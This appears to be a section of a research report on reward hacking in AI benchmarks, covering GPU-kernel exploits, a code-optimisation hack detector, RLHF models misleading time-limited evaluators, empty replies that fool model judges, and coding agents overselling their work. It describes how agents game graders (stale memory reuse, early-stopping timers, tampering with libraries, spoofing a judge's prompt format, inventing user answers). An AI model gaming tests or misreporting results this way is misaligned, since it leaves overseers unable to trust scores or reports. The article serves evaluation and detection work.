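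The second kernel ran 124 times faster. Its task was a 3D convolution, an average, a softmax (which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1) and some simpler steps. But the average left only one number in each list, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The final output was therefore the same constant for every input, so the kernel filled the output with that constant, as a comment in its code explains. The kernel is correct for the task as written, but it skips the convolution that the task's designers wanted to speed up.

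In February, Sakana had highlighted eight kernels for these simpler tasks, six of them for tasks its researchers later excluded. One of the other two, a kernel for layer normalisation, was 7.84 times faster than ordinary PyTorch but ran at only 0.69 times the speed of `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own automatic optimiser. A large speed-up may therefore result from comparing a kernel with a slow reference.

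The revised paper still reports real gains. On a new benchmark with varied inputs, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch in the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. The speedups were smaller in the backward pass, which training also needs. When Lange and colleagues tried other input sizes, the kernels for layer normalisation and a simple linear layer lost some of their advantage, while the kernel for a block of an image network kept it. Sakana AI has since put the revised paper's abstract on its announcement page, without the claim of 10 to 100 times faster kernels.

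Gains of this size fit what others have found. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an average speed-up of 1.56 times over the default `torch.compile` on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes entries to an outside contest with 245 submissions. Agents wrote every line of the kernel code, and the entries won a first, a second and a third prize.

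### Kernels that skip the work

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its benchmark, lists four common patterns in the hacks that the lab and others have seen.

One way to get a false speed record is through memory reuse, which is probably how Sakana's memory exploit worked. The grader runs the reference, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. When a program releases memory, its contents usually stay until something overwrites them. The new kernel then gets the same piece of memory for its output and does nothing. The grader reads the old answer, marks it correct, and records a very short time. Running the new kernel before the reference prevents this, and so does filling the memory with junk between the two runs.

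In another pattern, the agent writes a plausible CUDA kernel but never calls it, and a simpler function does the calculation instead. A reviewer who reads only the kernel could easily miss this.

Agents also call existing library functions instead of writing a kernel. This is a hack on KernelBench, which measures whether a model can write kernels, though it may be the best solution for a company that only wants fast code. In an apparent example from the February paper, Lange and colleagues present a translation of the image network ResNet-18 into a CUDA kernel, but the code they print calls PyTorch's own functions for convolution, normalisation and the other operations. It ran 1.04 times as fast as the original. The system later added its own kernel, which combined two small steps, and the speed-up rose to about 1.4 times.

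Other researchers have had to allow for this when using Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 tasks and checked it with a detector. If the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and tried the next fastest.

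In the remaining pattern, the timer stops too early. A program hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the result, so the timing code has to wait for the GPU to finish. Otherwise, it measures only how long the program took to hand over the work. The same error occurs if the kernel runs in one queue while the grader times another. o3 exploited this in METR's test by disabling the waiting step.

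Even accurate timing can be misleading for very small tasks. Dozens of KernelBench tasks took microseconds, so launching a kernel could take longer than the calculation itself. The developers enlarged the inputs until most tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds, with one simple operation going from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. They also repaired many of the 43 tasks that METR had filtered out of its version of the benchmark, including ones where a softmax always produced 1.

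The developers don't think these repairs are enough. They found that after each fix, agents came up with new exploits that were often harder to detect, and they recommend reading the code behind any high score.

### A limit set by memory speed

Some falsely reported speeds are physically impossible, and a reader can detect them without seeing the code. A kernel can't finish before the GPU has moved the necessary data between its main memory and its processors. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing reported times with the minimum time this transfer takes.

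Suppose a kernel has to apply a simple operation to every number in a 4096 by 4096 array. The array contains about 16.8 million numbers. At 32 bits, or 4 bytes, each, they take up 67 MB. The kernel has to read all of them and write a result of the same size, so it moves 134 MB in total. Nvidia's H100 GPU can move at most 3.35 TB per second:

**134 MB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 40 microseconds**

If the reference takes 60 microseconds and a kernel that does the work needs at least 40, the kernel can be at most 1.5 times as fast as the reference. To be 150 times as fast, it would have to finish in 0.4 microseconds, which would require memory 100 times as fast as the H100's.

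This calculation assumes that all the data passes through main memory. A GPU also has a cache, a smaller and faster memory that may still hold data from an earlier run. If the H100's 50 MB main cache were already full of input data, the remaining 84 MB would take about 25 microseconds, and the maximum speed-up would rise to 2.4. A much smaller array could fit entirely in the cache, and the limit would not apply. Testers can avoid the problem by clearing the cache before each timed run.

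For operations that need a lot of arithmetic, the processor's speed sets a second limit. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only about 0.03 milliseconds. The longer of the two times is the limit. Reaching it would require perfect efficiency, so even a reported time close to the limit is worth checking.

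Both limits apply to the kernel's running time, so they limit the speed-up only if the reference is reasonably efficient. In the case of Sakana's diagonal-matrix kernel, the reference does 137 billion operations for matrices of this size, while the kernel needs only about 17 million multiplications, so a 51-fold speed-up is quite possible. Passing the check also doesn't show that a kernel does all the required work, because it can skip half of it and still have a believable running time.

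### A 104-fold result that passed its checks

In January 2026, Wafer, a company that builds agents for writing kernels, published an example from its own tests. Its *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel for AMD's MI300X GPU that combined three neural-network steps, ending with a softmax. The grader accepted the kernel's output and recorded a 104.89x speed-up.

The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of on-chip memory, 256 more than the hardware allows, but AMD's software at the time launched it anyway. Parts of the kernel then read and wrote memory that contained arbitrary data, and the kernel returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

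The garbage passed because the tolerance was too loose for this task. The softmax produced 16,384 probabilities that added up to 1, so the average was about 0.00006. The grader accepted any difference up to 0.001, about 16 times the average. Even an output of all zeros would have passed unless one of the true probabilities was above 0.001.

Wafer's staff investigated because the speed-up looked wrong, but the kernel passed their existing checks a second time. Comparing the recorded time with the GPU's memory limit would have shown that it was impossible. One of the matrices the kernel had to read was 16,384 by 16,384, or about 1.07 GB. The MI300X can read at most about 5.3 TB per second, so reading that matrix once takes about 0.2 milliseconds, ten times as long as the kernel's recorded time.

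Wafer then added a check that runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires identical output each time. This catches garbage that changes between runs. It would not catch a kernel that returns the reference's old answer every time, and it may reject some correct kernels, since adding numbers in a different order can change the last digit.

Wafer calls this reward hacking, but the agent may have made a mistake. Its code is written to do the whole calculation. The main block of memory fitted the limit exactly, and the agent seems to have overlooked two small arrays that pushed the total over. The score is wrong whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

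### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

A kernel can be correct and run faster when tested alone, yet make no difference to the program that uses it. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference that preceded SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens. Agents had 100 steps to improve each of 43 KernelBench kernels and saw only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put each finished kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained.

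A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster on its own but did not speed up training, or if the training test failed. By this measure, 73.8 percent of the kernel results were hacks. Without any countermeasure, the rates were 70.5 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

Many of the results counted in these rates may not involve cheating. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2 percent of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. Training then takes 1 percent less time, a gain so small that ordinary variation between runs could hide it. A kernel that works in the forward pass may also fail in training because nobody asked for a backward pass. The 73.8 percent is better understood as the share of results in which a gain on the proxy brought no gain in training, which still matters to a company that wants cheaper training.

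With longer searches, the gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Most of the improvements in training speed apparently came early, while the proxy, kernel speed, kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the agents on 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult planning and packing problems. Here the agents saw their scores on a few test cases, and the researchers checked the results on the full set. In 46.8 percent of results, the score improved on the visible cases but not on the full set.

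To reduce hacking, the researchers had agents review their own work for signs of it. On the kernels, a review after each improvement lowered the hacking rate from 78.5 to 59.1 percent. Reviews after a random 15 percent of steps lowered it to 61.5 percent, but reviews after 10 or 20 percent of steps didn't help. Chance may explain part of this difference, since there is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work. On ALE-Bench, a review after each improvement raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

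A later experiment in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested a series of agents on KernelBench in the same way. The researchers had developed these agents by repeatedly rewriting the software around the model and keeping versions with better grades. Later versions hacked less often than earlier ones, although the grades had not measured hacking. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible, and the test covered only 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setup.

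### The GSO hack detector

Benchmarks for speeding up ordinary software have similar problems. GSO has more than 100 tasks from 10 codebases, and each task is based on a speed-up that an expert programmer had already made. An agent solves a task if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95 percent of the expert's speed-up.

In November 2025 the benchmark's developers added a detector, which Shetty and Jain (2025) describe. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria for telling a real improvement from a hack. GPT-5 judges each patch several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

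The hacking rate depends heavily on which attempts count:

| Attempts counted as hacks | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| All hacks, including those that failed the tests | 30 percent on average |
| Hacks that passed the correctness tests | 18 percent on average, up to 30 percent for o3 |
| Hacks that also reached 95 percent of the expert's speed-up | 1 to 5 percent |

The speed requirement removed most of the hacks, since crude tricks rarely matched the speed of an expert's code. But when Shetty and Jain penalised the remaining hacks, o3 fell from second place to sixth on the leaderboard and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth. Few attempts succeeded on this benchmark at the time, so even a small number of hacks could make up a large part of a model's score.

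In one clear case of grader tampering, o3 made the tests load a different copy of the numerical library NumPy from the one it was supposed to improve. Other cases are more debatable. For example, GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the answers in a table. The table covers all 65,536 possible inputs, so some programmers would accept this as a real, if narrow, optimisation. The detector's developers counted it as a hack because GPT-5 replaced the public function to speed up only the case that some tests used.

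Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a patch that had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but the patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers. This is fast, but it returns the wrong rows for a list such as 0, 1, 2, 7, 4. The shortcut could be a deliberate attempt to exploit gaps in the tests or just carelessness. Shetty and Jain tuned the hack detector by checking hundreds of the cases it had flagged, which helps reduce false alarms but can't show how many hacks it missed.

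## Persuading human and AI judges

Many tasks, such as writing an essay, answering a medical question or booking a hotel, have no test suite or timer, so a person or another language model usually has to judge the result. The judge's opinion of the work is then the proxy for its quality. An agent can improve that opinion by doing better work or by making poor work look better, as the simulated claw did when it only appeared to hold an object.

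*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as a sum:

**judge's score = true quality + bias + noise**

Noise is random error, which averages out over many judgements. Bias is anything else that reliably raises the score, such as length, flattery or an assurance that the answer is correct. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias only shifts every score by the same amount, so a judge that is equally generous to every answer does little harm to a comparison. The harmful biases are those a model can exploit by changing its answers.

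*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the score a model judge gave the agent's explanations. The judge favoured certain technical keywords, so the program made the agent begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The score went up even though the paragraph added no information.

### Human evaluators with a time limit

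Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can have this effect on people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the simulated robot to do a backflip. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts people's ratings.

In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second task, a model wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers checked the answers against the verdicts of readers with no time limit, and the programs against an average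 of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with ratings of similar arguments and once with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF (%) | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF (%) |
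|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. In the first, evaluators' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators were not putting in less effort; on the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

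Before training, the question-answering model often argued for one answer and then the other, which made its wrong answers easier to spot. After training, it argued consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set, and evaluators could easily find its mistake.

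### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training caused much of this effect. The training software cut the passages to about 480 tokens, and a check with GPT-4o suggested that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward was given no passage at all. The model being trained could therefore rarely learn which answer was right, though it could still learn to make its answers sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

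They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with full passages and the general-preference reward. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, the hacking did not return, although accuracy stayed near chance. The newer model or the changed prompts may therefore have mattered too.

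Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong. They say cutting text is common in training software and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check long documents. This is a reasonable defence of studying such conditions, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention either restriction.

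The critics found milder faults in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if those faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. So the original study is good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to please a poorly informed judge, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

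### Model judges that accept empty answers

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answer to each of 805 instructions with a reference model's answer and picks the better answer. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the instruction. It won 86.5 percent of comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for length, while the best verified result from a real model was 57.5 percent. On two other benchmarks, the null model scored 83.0, compared with 82.6 for the best real model, and 9.55 out of 10, compared with 8.96.

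Replies that tried ordinary persuasion, by praising themselves or asking for a high rating, won less than 1 percent of comparisons. The winning reply imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge misread where the answers began and ended. This is closer to grader tampering than to persuasion, and it exploits the same kind of weakness as WebArena's unmarked answers in the BenchJack audit. The length adjustment, meant to stop models from winning by padding their answers, helped the short null reply. Without the adjustment, the reply won 76.9 percent of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues designed the reply and refined it with a search program, so their result does not show that any real leaderboard entry cheated.

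*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later case that nobody designed. The researchers were training a model on reasoning problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge had the correct answer to each problem and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model was writing openings such as "Thought process:" with no solution after them, and the judge was marking them correct.

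The researchers then tried ten replies with no content, such as a single colon or a blank space, on a range of judges. On a benchmark covering many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted an average of 66.2 percent of them, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4 percent and GPT-4o 10.4 percent. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 each accepted less than 1 percent. The paper calls the failure widespread and lists o1 and Claude 4 among the affected models, but the rates differ so much that the choice of judge clearly matters.

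A flaw in a judge affects training only if the model exploits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which trick a model would learn first by multiplying how often the model produces it by how often the judge accepts it. For example, if a model answers with a lone bracket in 2 percent of attempts and the judge accepts 60 percent of these, the trick earns about 3.1 rewards in a training step with 256 attempts. Another trick that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, but that the model uses in only 1 percent of attempts, earns about 2.3 rewards, so the bracket should spread first.

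In all 12 main runs where a trick took hold, the first to do so had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first trick in only six. But Lyu and colleagues had taught their small model the tricks before training. Without this teaching, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and none took hold in the 300 steps of the control runs. Even with it, the tricks spread only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and so an accepted trick gained a large advantage.

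### When agents overstate their success

When a judge evaluates a multi-step agent, it often reads the agent's own account of its work along with the actions and screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested two versions of an agent on 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two completed almost the same share of tasks, but GPT-4o overstated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points. A second judge, GLM-4.1V, overstated it by 19.6 points.

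The instructions might also have changed what the agent did, so the researchers took 800 recorded runs and rewrote only the agent's commentary. In one run, the agent had to book a hotel from March 30 but clicked on March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly marked this as a failure. When the commentary was rewritten to claim that the website had confirmed March 30, the judge marked the run as a success, though the actions and screenshots were the same. Invented progress raised the rate at which GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted failed runs by 20 to 30 points. A confident tone without false claims typically raised it by 5 to 10.

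The researchers wrote or requested the misleading commentary in these experiments. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, examines what coding agents told people in ordinary use. The research group studied 8,600 transcripts, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's work.

Transluce counts a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports, and if the agent could easily have given an accurate report. For example, the agent might say that tests passed when it never ran them, leave out an error it saw, or describe work it did not do. Transluce does not require intent to deceive, and a later correction does not cancel a false claim. An agent can avoid the label by admitting the specific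 gap, for instance by saying that it could not test a page in a browser.

| Transcripts | Sessions judged | Any overselling (%) | Severe overselling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7 | 1.8 |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7 | 0.1 |

A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link. It had written the link's code and the site had updated successfully, so the claim was probably true.

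The 34.7 percent includes many small overstatements, since only about one in 19 of the SWE-chat sessions with overselling was severe. The severe figure was also checked more carefully. Claude Opus 5 judged all the transcripts, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against the verdict only in cases marked severe. Transluce compared its judge's verdicts with hand labels on a small set of transcripts but reports no error rate.

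The 34.7 percent figure is not a general rate for coding agents either, because Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 78 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and the rate in Transluce's own work was one-sixth as high. Transluce warns against comparing models on this data because people used them for different tasks. These users were not running evaluations, so overselling did not inflate a published score, but it would if a judge relied on the agent's summary without checking it.

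### Rubrics, reference answers and tools

The evidence on empty answers supports the view that these are faults of poor judges, and that evaluators can build better ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong and added them to the training data for two judges. On the many-subject benchmark, the retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty replies, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers. The larger judge accepted empty replies up to about 5 percent of the time on another benchmark. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a judge called xVerify accepted each trick on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and no model learned to exploit it.

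High accuracy on ordinary answers does not guarantee that a judge will resist tricks. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems. The more accurate judge (97.9 percent, compared with 93.3 percent) was fooled by a trick in all three runs, while the other was fooled in only one.

A rubric replaces a general impression with a list of specific criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubric. At regular intervals, three leading models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one.

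A better judge helped a great deal, but the rubric had its own weakness. After training with the strong judge, the three checking models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9 percent covered errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing these weights would fix the problem, and models may have their own biases when judging without a rubric.

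Warnings and rubrics also helped against misleading commentary. In *Gaming the Judge*, telling judges to distrust the agent's account reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral-12B, a smaller model, the effect fell only from 36 to 32 points. Rubrics helped less consistently.

Tuning a judge on a few examples can create false confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that, after tuning, agreed with human labels on 80 percent of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it agreed on 51.9 percent. If the full set included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41 percent.

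Reference material gives a judge something to check answers against. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), model judges compared answers with source passages, and people reviewed 25 cases where a judge seemed to have flagged a correct answer. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error that the researchers' labels did not cover, and none was a clear false alarm. This is good evidence that the judges' objections were sound, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed. Reference material doesn't always prevent mistakes, since the judge that accepted "Thought process:" had been given the correct answer.

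Tools let a judge inspect the result directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, describes a system called ProRe in which the judge sends its own queries to the live program instead of only reading the agent's log. The survey reports that this made rewards more precise and agents more successful. The benefit depends on which checks the judge runs. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs they were judging, but they mostly tried simple inputs, and the model's training had rewarded it for passing simple tests.

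## Why hacked results are missed at first

Testers caught some of the hacks in the earlier sections within days and missed others for years. The table compares six of them.

| Case | What the result looked like | Who noticed | What gave it away | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel for AMD's MI300X chip | 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch | The developer's staff | The number looked wrong | Before publication |
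| Sakana AI's kernels | Up to about 150 times as fast as PyTorch | Users of X | A record kernel was slow when they ran it | Days after the announcement |
| Poolside's Laguna M.1 on SWE-Bench Pro | A 20-point rise to about 64 percent | Poolside's staff | Other benchmarks had not risen | One weekend |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench Verified | 81.4 percent, just enough for first place | Outside readers | Transcripts showed the agent reading later commits | Days after the launch |
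| Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1 percent | Cursor | An AI auditor read 731 transcripts | Unknown |
| Horse classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007 | Level with a neural network | Researchers | Heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag | About ten years after the benchmark's release |

The first four results clashed with something people already knew or could quickly check. For example, a model with 40 billion parameters seemed unlikely to beat much larger ones. The last two looked normal. Nobody would be surprised to see a leading model do well on SWE-Bench Pro, or two image classifiers do equally well on horses. People found those hacks only by examining how the systems had reached their answers.

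The table can include only hacks that somebody found. Hacks with ordinary-looking scores may therefore be much more common than two in six.

### A score leaves out how the agent got it

When Opus 4.8 copied a fix from the web, the tests passed and the harness counted a success, just as it would have if the model had worked out the fix itself. Jain writes that Composer's score on the same benchmark was real "in the narrow sense that the harness produced it".

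The transcripts show the difference between hacked and genuine results, but they take a long time to read. At ten minutes each, Cursor's 731 transcripts would take one person about 122 hours, or three working weeks, and they cover only one model on one benchmark. Poolside's evaluation team now logs agents' network requests and is improving its transcript viewer. Adams and colleagues report that even simple improvements of this kind greatly help reviewers find faults.

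Reading a sample of transcripts can also miss a rare hack. SWE-bench's maintainers had read many transcripts before users pointed out the later-commits loophole in 2025. They said only recent models had started to exploit it, and only in a small fraction of runs. If a hack occurs in 1 percent of runs, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has a 61 percent chance of seeing no examples of it.

Sometimes nobody checks for cheating before publishing a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) notes that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100 percent on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 security tasks and had every transcript audited. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5 percent of attempts on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so only 26.1 percent of attempts were solved without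 it. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's own tests, which may have used a different harness, but the pass rate alone could not have ruled that out.

### Scores with a ceiling

METR found many of o3's hacks by reading the runs with unusually high scores. This worked on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, because a hack there could produce an impossibly good result. METR staff found hacks in three groups of tasks this way. They then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more, because many hacking attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores.

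The same method was useless on HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. Many of the tasks are pass/fail, and none gives a score above 1, so an agent that replaces the grader gets the same score as one that does excellent work. METR had to use another model to read the runs and flag suspicious ones for human review.

On a pass/fail benchmark, hacks can show up only as an unusual average score, and each hack changes the average very little. Correcting IQuest-Coder-V1's score lowered it by 5.2 points, enough to drop the model from first place, but a legitimate gain of that size from one model to the next would not have seemed unusual.

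Some hacks produce unremarkable scores even when the score has no ceiling. METR tried both search methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found five hacks in total. The search for high scores found only three of them.

### Running the same test again

A natural response to a doubtful result is to repeat the test. Wafer's staff reran their existing checks on their 104-fold kernel, and it passed again.

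Repeating a test helps with random error, such as small variations in timing, but not with a mistake the grader makes every time. A hundred repeats would make the wrong result look more reliable, because the average would have a very small margin of error.

The fault shows up only when something about the test changes. Wafer's kernel crashed immediately on a newer version of AMD's software, which does not launch kernels that request too much memory. X users ran Sakana's kernels themselves instead of relying on the company's timings. Cursor removed the agents' access to the answers and reran the benchmarks.

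Two organisations can also have the same fault in their test environments without knowing it. IQuest-Coder-V1's developer and Cursor both used outdated SWE-bench environments that still contained later commits. Similar scores from two copies of the same faulty environment are poor evidence that either score is right.

### Expected results get less checking

*Error detection bias in research*, a forum essay, argues that researchers check surprising results aggressively and expected ones casually. If a programming mistake replaces a correct but surprising result with the expected one, the mistake will probably go unnoticed. If this is right, published papers should contain more errors when their results match what the researchers expected.

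Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested the idea on 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first saw the results of six trials in which matching lessons to pupils' ability had raised test scores. They then analysed data from an invented trial of the same kind.

As a trap, the data recorded missing test scores as 99. The accompanying notes explained this, but applicants who forgot to remove the 99s got a wrong answer. Each applicant analysed two states, one after the other, in an order Ferman and Finamor chose at random. In one state, the mistake made the programme appear to raise scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, as the earlier trials suggested it should. In the other, it made the programme appear to lower them by about 0.16. The correct answer for both states was close to zero.

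The main analysis covered 788 applicants who had shown that they could run the calculation. In the first state, 7.8 percent spotted the mistake when it produced the expected gain, compared with 8.8 percent when it produced the surprising loss. Ferman and Finamor had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61).

After collecting the data, the researchers added a second comparison, using applicants who noticed the mistake only in the second state. Combining the two comparisons gave a difference of 1.4 percentage points, with people about 18 percent more likely to find the mistake when the result was surprising. If there were no real effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. The evidence for the asymmetry is therefore weak, particularly because they had not planned the more precise comparison.

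The experiment gives much stronger evidence that people miss mistakes in general. More than nine in ten applicants missed this one in the first state, even when the result contradicted everything they had just read. Better programmers noticed it more often, but showed no sign of being less affected by whether the result was expected.

Even a small difference in how often testers find faults that raise scores and faults that lower them turns random errors into a bias. Suppose 100 faults raise a benchmark's scores and another 100 lower them by the same amount. If testers find and fix 80 of the faults that lower scores but only 40 of those that raise them, 20 that lower scores and 60 that raise them remain. Scores will then be too high on average, although the faults were balanced at first.

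Developers can also miss hacks when they audit benchmarks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that o3 often failed, which is a poor way to find hacks, because hacks turn failures into passes.

AI developers also have a reason to want high scores, while the job applicants had nothing to gain from either result. The asymmetry could be larger at a company about to announce a new model, but the experiment can't show whether it is.

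### When it takes an expert

A reader may examine a suspicious result and still not know whether it is a hack. Two of Sakana's later kernels, for example, got their huge speed-ups by leaving out work. One skipped multiplications by zero, which is sensible, while the other skipped a calculation whose answer never changes, so its speed-up is almost no evidence of the system's skill. Only a reader who understands the mathematics can tell these cases apart.

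One of METR's own tasks allowed only a small set of PyTorch operations. Models often got very high scores by using forbidden operations, which the grader didn't always catch. METR's staff could not tell whether the models were breaking the rule to raise their scores or had forgotten it, so they left the task out of their count of hacks.

METR says that hacks are sometimes easy to recognise because the model describes what it is doing. In other cases, a reviewer has to know the subject and read the code closely. METR expects hacks to become harder to recognise as models improve, and warns that it may lose confidence in its own reviews.

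Experts make mistakes in these checks too. Wafer calculated that its kernel would have needed about 1.7 quadrillion operations per second for the matrix multiplication alone, which it put at roughly 1,000 times the chip's peak speed. AMD lists the peak for this kind of arithmetic at about 163 trillion operations per second, so the kernel's apparent speed was about 10 times the peak by Wafer's way of counting operations, or about 20 times by AMD's. Wafer was still right that the result was impossible, but a similar error could matter when a kernel's apparent speed is closer to the peak.

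### Why moderate hacks are harder to find

A simple calculation shows how much the size of a result affects the chance that it is a hack. The percentages are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose testers have 100,000 kernel results, of which 2 percent are hacked. Half of the hacked results show a speed-up of more than ten times, but only 0.1 percent of the honest ones do. A speed-up of about 1.5 times appears in 20 percent of honest results and 10 percent of hacked ones.

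| Reported speed-up | Honest results | Hacked results | Share hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times | 98 | 1,000 | 91 percent |
| About 1.5 times | 19,600 | 200 | 1 percent |
| Anything else | 78,302 | 800 | 1 percent |
| All results | 98,000 | 2,000 | 2 percent |

The same calculation for any range of scores is:

**share hacked = hp ÷ (hp + (1 − h)q)**

Here *h* is the share of all results that are hacked, *p* is the share of hacked results that fall in the range, and *q* is the share of honest results that do. For speed-ups above ten times, *p* is 500 times as large as *q*, so almost every such result is a hack even though hacks are rare overall. For speed-ups near 1.5 times, *p* is half of *q*, so a result there is less likely to be a hack than one picked at random from all results.

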